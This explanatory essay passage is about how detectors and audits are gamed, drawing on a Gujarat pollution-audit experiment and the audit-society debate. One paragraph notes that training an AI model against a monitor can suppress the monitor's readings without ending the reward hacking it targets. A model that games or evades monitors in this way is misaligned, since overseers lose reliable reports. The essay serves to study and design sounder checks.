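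Suppose an organisation has 100 metrics, of which 10 are broken. Its detector flags 9 of the 10 and, for simplicity, no sound ones. Head office tells managers to clear their flags by the end of the year. The managers repair half of the flagged metrics and alter the other half just enough to clear the flag, for instance by changing which months the metric covers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
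| Metrics flagged | 9 | 0 |
| Metrics broken, on average | 10 | 5.5 |
| Chance that an unflagged metric is broken | 1.1% | 5.5% |

The 5.5 broken metrics consist of 4.5 that managers disguised and one that the detector missed at the start. The organisation is better off than before, but by much less than the detector's results suggest. A clean verdict is also weaker evidence than it was, and running the same detector again won't find the remaining faults.

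Managers can cause this without understanding the detector or meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a manager keeps rewording a broken survey and resubmitting it, and each version has a 10% chance of getting past the detector. After seven versions, there is a 52% chance that at least one has passed, even if no rewording fixed the survey. She may believe that the last change solved the problem.

### When the detector's makers have targets too

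A detector can also get worse without managers doing anything, because the people who build it have their own scores to improve. If the organisation judges them by how few complaints they receive, they have a reason to make the detector less sensitive, because managers complain about flags but nobody complains about a broken metric it misses. Raising the alarm threshold so that it flags 3 of 10 broken metrics instead of 9 might remove two thirds of the complaints, but it would also increase the number of misses from 1 to 7.

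Accuracy can be just as misleading a target. If 10 out of 100 metrics are broken, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of sound and broken metrics prevents this, but developers can still raise a detector's average accuracy by improving it on the easy cases, as RH-Detect's uneven results across sources suggest.

Hiding the detector's details from managers doesn't help if its makers have made it insensitive. Testing it on fresh cases would expose the insensitivity, but might not show how it performs once managers have a bonus at stake. In AI, training a model against a detector can lower the detector's readings without ending the behaviour it is meant to detect. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training was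 a poor guide to its usefulness during training.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when auditors no longer gain from giving a clean verdict. The auditors judged factories rather than metrics, but the incentive problem is the same.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. There were formal safeguards, such as the regulator's power to strike off auditors who filed false reports and a rule that no firm could audit the same plant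 for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

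- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

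Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The regulator never saw these results, and they didn't affect anyone's pay. They served only to measure how truthful ordinary audits were.

| Readings near the end of year two | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), old rules | 73% | 19% |
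| Airborne particles just under the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit, old rules | About 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants, within the limit, new rules | About 67% | About 62% |

The re-checks showed that the true readings didn't bunch just under the limit as the reported ones did. This ruled out an innocent explanation for the bunching, that plants cleaned up only as much as the law required. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, though some auditors evidently continued to make them.

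Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the new rules applied. The result therefore wasn't due to more honest firms volunteering to work under the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

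More honest reports reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on them, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by under half.

Plants polluted less under the new rules than under the old ones, but over the two years the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 15 percentage points lower. Anyone who relied on the audit reports alone would have concluded that the reform had failed.

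The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but there was no randomised comparison for that part. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, re-checks do little if plants can still hire lenient auditors, and without re-checks an auditor can take the higher pay without reporting more honestly.

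### Auditing as a ritual

*The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In a 1994 paper with the same main title, Power argued that submitting to an audit gives an organisation legitimacy "regardless of the operational substance of audit". Auditors often examine an organisation's internal checks instead of its work, and the organisation arranges its work to make it auditable. The public rarely learns whether an audit succeeded, so a failure tends to produce demands for more auditing. On this account, auditing can become a ritual that comforts people whether or not it detects anything.

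Gujarat's ordinary audits fit this description well. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them. It lost, and plants kept paying for the audits.

But the new rules turned the same procedure into a useful check within two years. Whether auditing was just a ritual therefore depended on how auditors got work, what they were paid for, and whether anyone re-checked their readings.

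Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, had already objected that Power's account leaves out audits that work and the people who would benefit from them, such as employees and creditors who could limit their losses if auditors warned them in time. One of her examples is a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to Nike workers in Vietnam. She cites it to show that even audits commissioned by companies can produce results those companies don't welcome.

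The experiment refutes the claim that audits must become rituals, but not the weaker claim that they often do. Pollution in a chimney is a physical quantity that a second team can measure again. But Power was also concerned with audits of things such as university research, where a second team might have no better way to measure quality than the first. Two years is also too short to show whether the re-checks themselves would eventually have become a formality. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to criticisms about the mechanism that makes these effects persist, and proposes a model of how audit trails develop inside organisations.

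### Protecting the detector

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes ways to make a metric harder to game, including randomisation, secrecy and diversification. These methods can also protect a detector, but each has drawbacks.

Random inspection is cheaper than checking everything, but the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cases that inspectors don't examine. Suppose a manager gains £2,000 by disguising a broken metric. If inspectors examine one metric in five and always recognise a disguise, the penalty has to exceed £10,000 to deter her. If they examine one in twenty, it has to exceed £40,000. Penalties that large do serious harm when an inspector is wrong. In Gujarat, the typical re-check came ten days after the audit, and emissions could have changed for legitimate reasons in between. The pay formula therefore averaged the differences between audit and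 re-check over nine pollutants, and the least accurate auditors still received two thirds as much as the most accurate.

Assigning inspectors at random has a separate drawback when they need time to understand what they are inspecting. A financial auditor, for example, has to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Secrecy makes it harder for managers to tailor a metric to the detector, but they can't learn from a verdict they don't understand, or challenge it if it is wrong. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness, and that the law may require transparency. Secrecy also becomes less effective if managers can resubmit as often as they like, since they can learn more about the detector from each verdict. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the colleges would re-check 20% of readings, but not which ones. An organisation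 can likewise publish its rules and conceal only which metrics it will inspect.

Using several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. The manager who kept rewording her survey needed seven attempts for a better than even chance of passing one detector. If she had to pass two whose errors were independent, each version would have a 1% chance of passing both, and she would need 69 attempts. However, adding detectors also produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of sound metrics, and a flag from either counts, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%. Two detectors that rely on the same data may also miss the same failures.

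An organisation can also keep one detector purely for measurement and never reward or punish anyone based on its results. The re-checks of plants under the old rules worked this way, and without them nobody would have known how many of the ordinary reports were false. The drawback is that the organisation can't act on the particular faults it finds without turning the detector into a target. In Gujarat, this left the regulator unaware of specific plants that were breaking the law.

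Even a detector with no consequences can influence the people it measures. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately on plants under the old rules if those plants had recently been re-checked, probably because the auditors realised that re-checks were possible. This was good for the environment, but later re-checks could have made ordinary audits look more honest than they had been before the re-checks began.

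Periodic checks against the goal don't rely on any detector, but they are expensive. The final pollution survey in Gujarat needed 2,953 samples from 408 plants. A smaller check can easily miss the problem. If 5 of an organisation's 100 metrics are still broken and it thoroughly investigates 20 chosen at random, it has about a one in three chance of finding none of the broken ones. It would have to investigate 45 to reduce that chance below 5%.

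### Who checks the last check

Checking a detector need not lead to an endless chain of checks, because being used as a check doesn't by itself make something unreliable. In the earlier example, the damage arose because managers gained by clearing their flags and could keep trying until they succeeded. People have little reason to adapt to a check that nobody gains by passing, and if it is also rare, they have few chances to learn what it responds to. Such a check will usually take a lot of work, because it has to examine the goal directly instead of relying on a convenient substitute.

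The sales firm could make its final check a yearly review in which outside accountants reconstruct the profit from a random sample of clients. The firm would pay the accountants the same fee whatever they found, and no manager's bonus would depend on the result. The review could still be wrong, but not for the same reason as the satisfaction score.

An employer can also test a checker without employing another one above it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports the change. The sales firm could secretly add a few fictitious discounted sales to the accountants' sample. If the accountants failed to report the discounts, the firm would know that the review was unreliable. This tests only for faults that the firm has thought of, so it can't show that the accountants would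 find an unfamiliar one.

The last check in Gujarat could also have been wrong. The colleges that did the re-checks also collected most of the samples for the final pollution survey. If they had been more lenient towards plants under the new rules, pollution would have seemed to fall when it hadn't. There is no sign that this happened, but Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

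An organisation can always add another check, but at some point the next check will cost more than it saves. Suppose the sales firm thinks there is a 5% chance that its yearly review is wrong, and that a wrong review would cost it £200,000. A further check that caught half of those errors would save £5,000 on average, so it is worth adding only if it costs less than that.
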